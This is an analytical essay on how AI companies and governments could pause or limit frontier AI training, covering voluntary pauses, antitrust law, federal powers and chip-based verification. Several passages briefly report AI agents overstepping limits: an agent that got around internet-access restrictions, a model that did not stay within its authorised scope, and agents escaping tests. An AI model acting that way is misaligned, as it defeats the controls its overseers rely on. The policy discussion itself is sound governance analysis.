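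Written promises have also been a poor guide to behaviour because companies sometimes show restraint without them. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from the month it dropped its pledge until June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but not what Anthropic did with it internally.

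### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

OpenAI's pauses began with the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman said had forced the company to stop training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic then announced a pause in some of its riskier training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that every major laboratory had reported cyber incidents by then, so each company had its own reasons to stop, whatever the other did. Fortune (2026) described the two as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Both kept selling their models, with Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI beginning to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

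Later in September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public could see that OpenAI did not release the model, but had only the company's word for the training pause, because OpenAI did not reach agreements with embedded assessors until November.

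Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the same week as OpenAI's pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. If he is right, OpenAI was behind for some weeks while it held back its own next model, GPT-6.1, which is a real commercial cost. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, though, whether GPT-6.1 would have beaten Opus 5.5.

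Anthropic's latest delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. The company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. The only public evidence for the original date is Anthropic's own statement, but METR's embedded team could probably confirm the delay. That would be an easy way to practice checking a real limit.

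The delay hasn't yet visibly hurt Anthropic. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, because postponing pretraining affects only a model that customers would not have seen for months. Its shares had fallen below their $83 listing price the week before the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh, and they closed 15.9% higher on the day, at $106.45, though buying by index funds makes the rise hard to interpret. How much the delay hurts Anthropic will depend on whether Google, OpenAI or SpaceXAI uses the six weeks to get ahead. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, and it would be half of a three-month lead.

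All these pauses lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies decided when to end them. The pauses show that companies will sometimes accept delays for safety. But nobody has yet kept or broken a joint limit on frontier AI, so the record does not show how companies would respond to a rival caught cheating.

### Reputation and revenue

Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to reward companies for responsible conduct. Even a modest reward would make a large difference in the repeated game. If a good reputation added 1 to the monthly value of keeping to the limit, R would rise from 3 to 4, and with d at 0.9 the tolerable delay would grow from six months to 13. But recruits and customers can reward only conduct they can see. They can see that a company has let evaluators in, but not that it has refrained from a secret training run.

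Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practice, when it could encourage better practice from second place. He also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's appeal. Both points are fair, but the second is hard to test because the main evidence for the strategy is Amodei's own account of what candidates told other companies.

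Anthropic's bills, however, would make it harder to keep to a limit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and even in default. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its agreements with its rival SpaceXAI alone will cost a total of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks of that is about $4.3 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it trains a new model. It could still use the chips to serve customers during a training delay, so the whole sum would not be wasted, but it would owe the same amount if a rival's better model attracted those customers.

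Investors now have high expectations too. Mowshowitz described growth of 45% in three months as "not good" for Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Even so, Anthropic is better protected from its shareholders than most listed companies. Its founders together control a share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so investors who dislike a delay cannot outvote them. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it can afford to wait six weeks. A year would be much harder, mainly because customers might leave while its computing contracts continued.

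As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic also tells investors that it will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with Amodei's call for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though the two look awkward together, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still plan to race until there is one.

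### A pause that starts with a failed test

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the first full design for such a rule in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test, rather than a date or a cap, would start a pause. The model's developer would stop training and selling that model and similar ones, and would stop publishing related research. Other developers would receive a warning and do the same. They would all then investigate and add safeguards, and resume work once the models met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

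They described four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
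| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least and thought a mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They wanted a legal requirement eventually. They doubted that companies would sign a binding contract with one another, and antitrust law might forbid it. A company could also treat a contractual fine as the price of continuing, so they suggested tying penalties to revenue. In the repeated game, a fine worth 20 on discovery, ten times the monthly gain from cheating, would extend the tolerable delay at d = 0.9 from six months to ten.

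They also saw that companies might abuse the scheme. A company that was behind could press for a pause to catch up, and a leader could dishonestly trigger one to hold back its competitors. Public test methods and whistleblower protection would make it riskier to raise a false alarm. However, "similar models" remained undefined, and every company would want a definition that excluded its own models. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that nobody had evidence the scheme would work.

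The events of summer 2026 were close to the voluntary version. OpenAI's agents did something dangerous, this became public, employees called for preparations for a slowdown, and each company chose its own response. Under the stronger versions, a failed test of that kind would have required Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, to stop work on similar models until someone other than their own managers allowed them to resume.

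Companies have since built parts of the mutual auditor. METR has tested models from four of them and now has agreements to work inside two, but it cannot make one company pause because of what it finds at another. A binding agreement is further away. Alaga and Schuett hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, would make a commitment to pause a condition of membership. More than three years later, no such commitment binds its members. Amodei's proposed law comes closest to the legal version.

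### Signing before the others have signed

Companies could reduce the risk of acting alone by signing a commitment that takes effect only when named rivals have signed too. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others did was a step in this direction, but it gave rivals nothing to sign. A usable commitment would name the companies, the quantity they limit, the level of the limit, the starting date and the person who judges breaches. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI asked every frontier laboratory to promise never to build superintelligence if doing so would mean losing control, but it too left most of these terms open.

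Choosing which companies to name is awkward because each one named gets a veto. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of signing. If the commitment needs all four, it has a 41% chance of taking effect. If any three are enough, the chance rises to 82%, but the fourth may stay out and race. Accepting that risk would be reasonable if the missing company were a year behind, but much less so if it were SpaceXAI with a model nearly as good as the leader's.

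A conditional commitment protects a company only on the first day. After that, the company needs to know quickly whether the others are keeping to the limit, which is the main reason to share an auditor. If the auditor could expose a breach within two months, the companies in the worked example would keep to the limit at either value of d.

Auditors make mistakes, however. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each month and any alarm ends the agreement, the agreement has only a 54% chance of lasting a year. Companies would do better to have the auditor investigate first, and then let the other companies respond in proportion to the breach. If one company started a training run a month early, for instance, the others could start theirs a month early too, and the limit would continue afterwards. This weakens the punishment a little but makes the agreement much less likely to end by accident.

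Alaga and Schuett also suggest pressing cloud providers to enforce a pause by temporarily restricting a customer's access to computing. This could be powerful, because even the largest developers rent much of their computing. But NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's major cloud providers also compete with it through their own models. A company that gains when its customer stops work shouldn't decide whether that customer has cheated, so the auditor would have to decide.

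Companies could also start with a small limit and tighten it in stages. If smaller stakes halved every payoff, an honest company would lose half as much by trusting the wrong rival. The temptation to cheat would remain, because the right-hand side of the formula would stay the same. Each stage would also show how quickly the auditor can find a breach before the stakes rise. The last stage should not be fixed in advance, since a company that knows when restraint will end has little reason to keep to the limit near the end.

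Anthropic's 14-day wait would make a good first stage. It delays research so little that a company that kept to it could lose only a few days to a rival that cheated. METR already has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though OpenAI would have to broaden their assignment. If the two companies adopted the same wait on condition that both let METR check it, they would have a joint limit within one generation of models. Google and SpaceXAI could join for the next generation. If Anthropic and OpenAI could not agree even on a 14-day wait, an agreement among all the leading companies to wait 60 or 90 days would be very unlikely without a law.

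## May competitors agree to slow down, and who can compel them?

If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to wait 14 days before using new models in research, they might break American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Either company may lawfully wait on its own. The legal risk comes from the mutual promise that would make the wait a common limit.

Public statements have already led customers to sue. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a case against the four developers in a federal court in California. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the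 essay. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

### Why a promise to go slower can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must also prove an agreement. Companies that separately decide to do the same thing do not break section 1, even if each expects the others to follow. The subscribers' case looks weak on this point because the September endorsements named no limit or date, though private messages might contain more evidence of an agreement.

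If there was an agreement, the court asks what kind. Courts treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", according to an analysis of pacing agreements by the American law firm Holland & Knight. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or restrict output. The plaintiff does not have to prove that such an agreement did harm, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

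In an ordinary output cartel, producers agree to sell less so that the price rises. AI companies that slowed down together could still sell as many answers as before, but from weaker models than competition would have produced. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat this as an output restriction, since the companies would be limiting the quality of their products or how fast they develop them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic (*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*) that the companies had weakened their own position by describing their aim as a slowdown, because competition economists look at output before motives.

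A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI companies would make almost the same argument if they said that competing on speed leads to dangerous models. One antitrust expert polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the case arguably stops courts and agencies from accepting greater safety as an excuse for less competition.

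David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic, he argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects it. Under that doctrine, partners in a legitimate joint project may accept restrictions that the project reasonably needs. His argument is clever because it treats safety as a benefit to competition, which a court may consider. But the companies would need a real joint project, such as shared research on monitoring, and would have to show that it could not work without the slowdown. An agreement only to delay training would probably fail that test.

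A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damage, and any one of the companies in the agreement may have to pay the whole sum. If 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%, the damage is $240 million a year and the award is three times that, or $720 million. The Sherman Act also provides for up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes, so a publicly announced safety agreement would be an unlikely target, but a company's lawyers will still raise the risk.

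### Sharing findings, setting standards and agreeing on a pace

The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies do together:

| Joint activity | Example | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Warning rivals how agents escaped from a test | Low, if the companies keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Adopting a common standard | Using the same test for deception | Moderate, mainly if the standard shuts out smaller rivals |
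| Agreeing on a pace | Promising not to start pretraining before March | High |

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful template for sharing warnings about AI models, but adds that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates, capabilities or the speed of development.

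Companies already cooperate on topics that carry less antitrust risk. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but in his essay, which Holland & Knight quotes, he says only that "some forms" of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and need government support. Both men can be right, since OpenAI doesn't need permission to warn Google about a dangerous fault, but might well need it to agree with Google on a training date.

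Uncertainty about the law can discourage even the safer kinds of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may keep companies from testing each other's unreleased models. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, though fear of leaking trade secrets could explain that as well as antitrust concerns could.

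The kind of gate Pachocki proposes is harder to classify because it combines a standard with a limit. Companies that agree on a test for monitoring share a standard if each decides alone what to do when its model fails, but they restrict development if they also agree to stop training after a failure. Bergmayer suggests that the companies could have concentrated on joint safety procedures and let slower releases follow. That would be easier to defend in court, but it would give each company less assurance that the others will stop.

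### Ways to get permission

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, which Holland & Knight calls "only partial". Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing pay only single damages for the conduct they described. In the example above, that would reduce the award from $720 million to $240 million. But the Act's definition of a venture generally excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research, except where necessary to protect the venture's secrets. The Act could protect Anthropic and OpenAI if they studied deception together, but it would hardly cover a promise to delay their separate training runs.

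Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. Several experts in the Chamber of Commerce's poll recommended this. A favourable letter would remove much of the risk of a federal lawsuit, but it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it.

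Officials have been more open to this route than to an exemption. In September Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern and said the administration was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance to address AI. Nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. New guidance would fill a gap, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 the agencies began seeking public input on what should replace those guidelines.

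Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said in September, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance in Congress too. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also oppose an exemption. Kanter argues that legitimate safety work doesn't need one because it is already legal.

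Kanter is right about sharing safety findings, but he doesn't address the part that may be illegal, which is where Amodei wants help. If Congress agreed with Amodei, it could pass a narrow exemption that names the permitted limit, requires the companies to report every meeting to the government, and expires after a year or two. A broad exemption for "safety" would be much easier to abuse. One expert in the Chamber's poll pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors.

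Government mediation without a statute would be risky. Oil companies that carried out a plan to support prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of it and encouraged it, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. Rivals may still lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint requests to government. The employees' July statement asked for government action, so it is probably protected, although the subscribers cite it as early evidence of a conspiracy. Once a statute requires every company to wait, each can obey it without agreeing on anything with its rivals. This is the main legal advantage of Amodei's waiting period over Pachocki's agreement among developers.

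European law would pose a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction is indispensable. The European Commission has fined carmakers that cooperated on cleaning exhaust gases and agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fines at about $1 billion. Companies can therefore break the rule without fixing prices. But the case is a poor guide to agreements meant to protect the public, because the carmakers had agreed to hold back a technology that protected it. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so companies that sell in Europe would need legal advice there too.

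### One accord with two names

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September does not limit how fast they develop AI. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. October articles about the Joint Commitment, such as Londono's, are therefore about this accord of 29 September, not a later agreement. The term "super intelligence" is also misleading. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so the accord covers frontier models in general.

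The signatories were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of the company's board supervises both. The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, so the companies would take a legal risk by discussing training dates there.

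The two-page accord sets no penalty or deadline and names no official who can inspect a company. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage according to which it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, as AI develops. The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it might sue one that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

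The Justice Department may give companies a little more reason to keep to the accord. On 3 December, it published guidance for companies that use AI and cited the accord on the need for strong internal controls (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). If something went wrong, a company that had ignored its commitments might therefore find it harder to persuade prosecutors that it had acted responsibly. But the guidance states that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI. The department's new task force concentrates on foreign actors, fraud and other unlawful uses, and is supposed to favour innovation "without burdensome regulation" (The National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

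### Could the president order a slowdown now?

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could make companies pace development today with "essentially no further preparation". Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check compliance if the penalties were harsh enough. Its claim is about what is practical. It offers no legal analysis, and the only statute it names is the Defense Production Act. It also accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits.

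The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Government lawyers could argue that an order to use data centres for serving customers and not for training is an allocation of facilities. The companies would reply that Congress wanted to help the government obtain things it needed, not to stop people from making them. They could add that the Act restricts the president's control over the civilian market unless a material is scarce and essential to defence. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

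The Act provides firmer support for collecting information. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could probably restore the reporting requirement more easily than impose a ban on training.

The Act also contains a little-known antitrust defence for companies that make voluntary agreements under government supervision to help with national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate companies that supplied medical equipment during the pandemic. The provision might cover joint work on defending computers against AI agents. An agreement to slow AI development would fit it less well, because Congress was thinking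 mainly of preparedness and greater supply.

Other powers are narrower. Emergency economic powers apply to dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and export controls apply to technology that leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. Neither gives the president a clear way to stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

A company that sued over such an order would have strong precedents. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him the power. In 2022, it ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. A judge could suspend the order within days while the case continued. Companies might also argue that the government had taken their property without compensation, or that restricting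 software restricts speech, though those arguments look weaker against a temporary safety rule.

The AI Futures Project is therefore right if "the US government" includes Congress, which has broad power over commerce between states. It is probably wrong about a lasting limit that the president imposes alone, and this president doesn't want one.

### Bills in Congress, and the states' own laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier examples would reach that figure in about 29 days. The disputed provisions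 concern risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which help outsiders evaluate a company but do not limit its pace.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for tougher proposals, ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. One newly elected representative, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause. The law firm expects the new Congress to press for frontier model safety legislation but is unsure what will pass under a divided government.

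Democrats will have majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The current bills also expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

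Democrats have not decided who will handle the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from their own committees.

Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. Technology companies wanted a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a bill. An early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years. The later July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum,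 so stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Whether a federal waiting period set a floor or a ceiling for the states would matter a good deal. If Congress required 60 days and California required 90, companies working in California would have to wait 90 days under a federal floor but only 60 under a ceiling. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, so the state could slow two of the leading developers unless they moved the work elsewhere. A state limit would also avoid part of the antitrust problem, since companies obeying a state's command are not conspiring with one another.

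CCIA, a technology trade group, wants one national standard and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument when he warns that conflicting rules burden small companies most, but a law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP affects few of them.

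Utah state representative Doug Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia, a Republican, would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption on deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models. Fiefia's division makes more sense once a strong federal law exists, because an escaped agent can cross state borders. Until then, Mowshowitz's division at least lets states regulate frontier models.

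The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's when the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can still strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal law.

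### What an enforceable law would need

To be enforceable, a limit must state a duty that a judge can apply. "Do not use a new model for capability research until 60 days after its final version is complete" is much clearer than "develop AI responsibly", though the law would still have to define "research" and "complete". Congress should set the number of days itself and state how far an agency may extend it. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, an agency that based such a limit on a vague safety mandate would probably lose in court.

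The agency also needs the right to see a company's records without its agreement. A company should have to keep its training logs, access settings and computing accounts for a fixed time, and let officials question employees under oath. Destroying or faking records should be an offence in itself. Otherwise, a company expecting a large fine for a breach would do better to delete the evidence. The METR researchers who investigated OpenAI in August could only ask for data, whereas officials with a warrant or a subpoena could compel the company to provide it.

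Officials must also understand the information they collect. The Decoder reports that Amodei compares the agency he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. But the FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that couldn't hire enough engineers would come to depend on AI companies in the same way. It could use outside evaluators such as METR, but it should choose and pay them itself.

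An AI agency may have to act quickly, during training, whereas aircraft inspectors can usually wait until a company wants to sell its aircraft. If a prohibited run takes 100 days, officials discover it on day 40, and a court needs three months to decide, the run will finish a month before the judgment. The law should therefore let the agency stop a run immediately for a short period, perhaps two weeks, and require a judge to review the order within days. The developer could save the partly trained model and resume if the agency was wrong, so a mistaken order would delay the run and leave chips idle but wouldn't destroy the work already done.

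Fines would have to be far larger than those in existing AI laws. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The European Union's maximum of 3% of revenue would cost a company with $60 billion in revenue $1.8 billion. If the company had an 80% chance of being caught, that fine would deter only breaches worth less than about $1.4 billion. Deterring the $10 billion secret training run in the earlier example would take a fine of more than $12.5 billion, or about 21% of revenue. The agency might have to ask a court to impose it, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that defendants facing civil fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial.

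A smaller fine would be enough if the agency could also take away what the company gained. The FTC has ordered companies to delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data, and a new law could do the same for models trained in breach of a limit. Suppose that deletion removes only 80% of the $10 billion gain, because the engineers still remember what they learned. The fine would then need to exceed only $4.5 billion. Deletion would need to cover copies and any later models that learned from the forbidden one, which is another reason to keep good records.

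A penalty in time might work even better, since nobody would have to estimate the dollar value of a head start. If a company started a training run a month early and had a one-in-two chance of exposure, the agency would have to bar it from training for more than two months. Its rivals could keep training during the ban, so the company would lose the lead it had tried to gain.

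## Can states check each other's AI training?

Most proposals for checking whether another state is keeping to a limit on AI training start with its chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, set out a design that much of the later work builds on. Inspectors would track every large stock of AI chips, the chips would record traces of what they compute, and the inspectors would compare those traces with the owner's account of its training runs.

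Checking a limit this way means counting the chips, locating them, learning what they compute, and searching for undeclared sites. A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it will pick the one where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a false training record but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a cheating state would build the data centre rather than falsify the record.

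### How many chips a forbidden run needs

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 6.2 × 10^21 in 180 days. Dividing a limit by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach the limit in that time.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 180 days | Servers with eight chips each | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 16,000 | 2,000 | 22 megawatts |
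| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,600 | 200 | 2.2 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 160 | 20 | 0.2 megawatts |

The last column is based on an assumed draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of power for the server and cooling. A set of 16,000 chips needs an industrial building and a large grid connection, while 160 would fit in one room and use about as much electricity as a supermarket.

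Low limits are therefore much harder to police. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which covers a limit of 10^26 but not the treaty's limit of 10^24. To catch much smaller runs, states would have to inspect ordinary companies' computers and measure precisely enough to tell a small violation from random error.

### Counting the chips and locating them

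A chip registry would list every AI chip with its serial number, owner and location, from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors would choose entries at random and ask to see those chips. In Shavit's design, they would check the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, to confirm that the owner has not secretly passed the chip on. An owner who doesn't want foreigners in its data centre could take out the chip's server, remove the storage and send the rest to a neutral site.

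Suppose a state declares a million chips but has secretly moved 16,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 143 chips chosen at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one that the state can't produce. If the state has moved only 160, inspectors must ask to see about 14,300 for the same chance.

A registry can't track chips that were never registered. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find about 98.5%. If the world has ten million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP in half a year. These chips would probably belong to many owners in many countries, so no one could easily use them together, but a government that set out to collect them would need only some of them for one such run.

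Between inspections, states could check where chips are by timing their replies to a trusted server. The server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if somebody has extracted its key. The method gives only a rough position and doesn't show what the chip is computing.

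Nvidia already has software that does part of this. It introduced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for companies to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips (NVIDIA, 2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it also provides cryptographic evidence that the hardware is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has used network delays to estimate where chips are.

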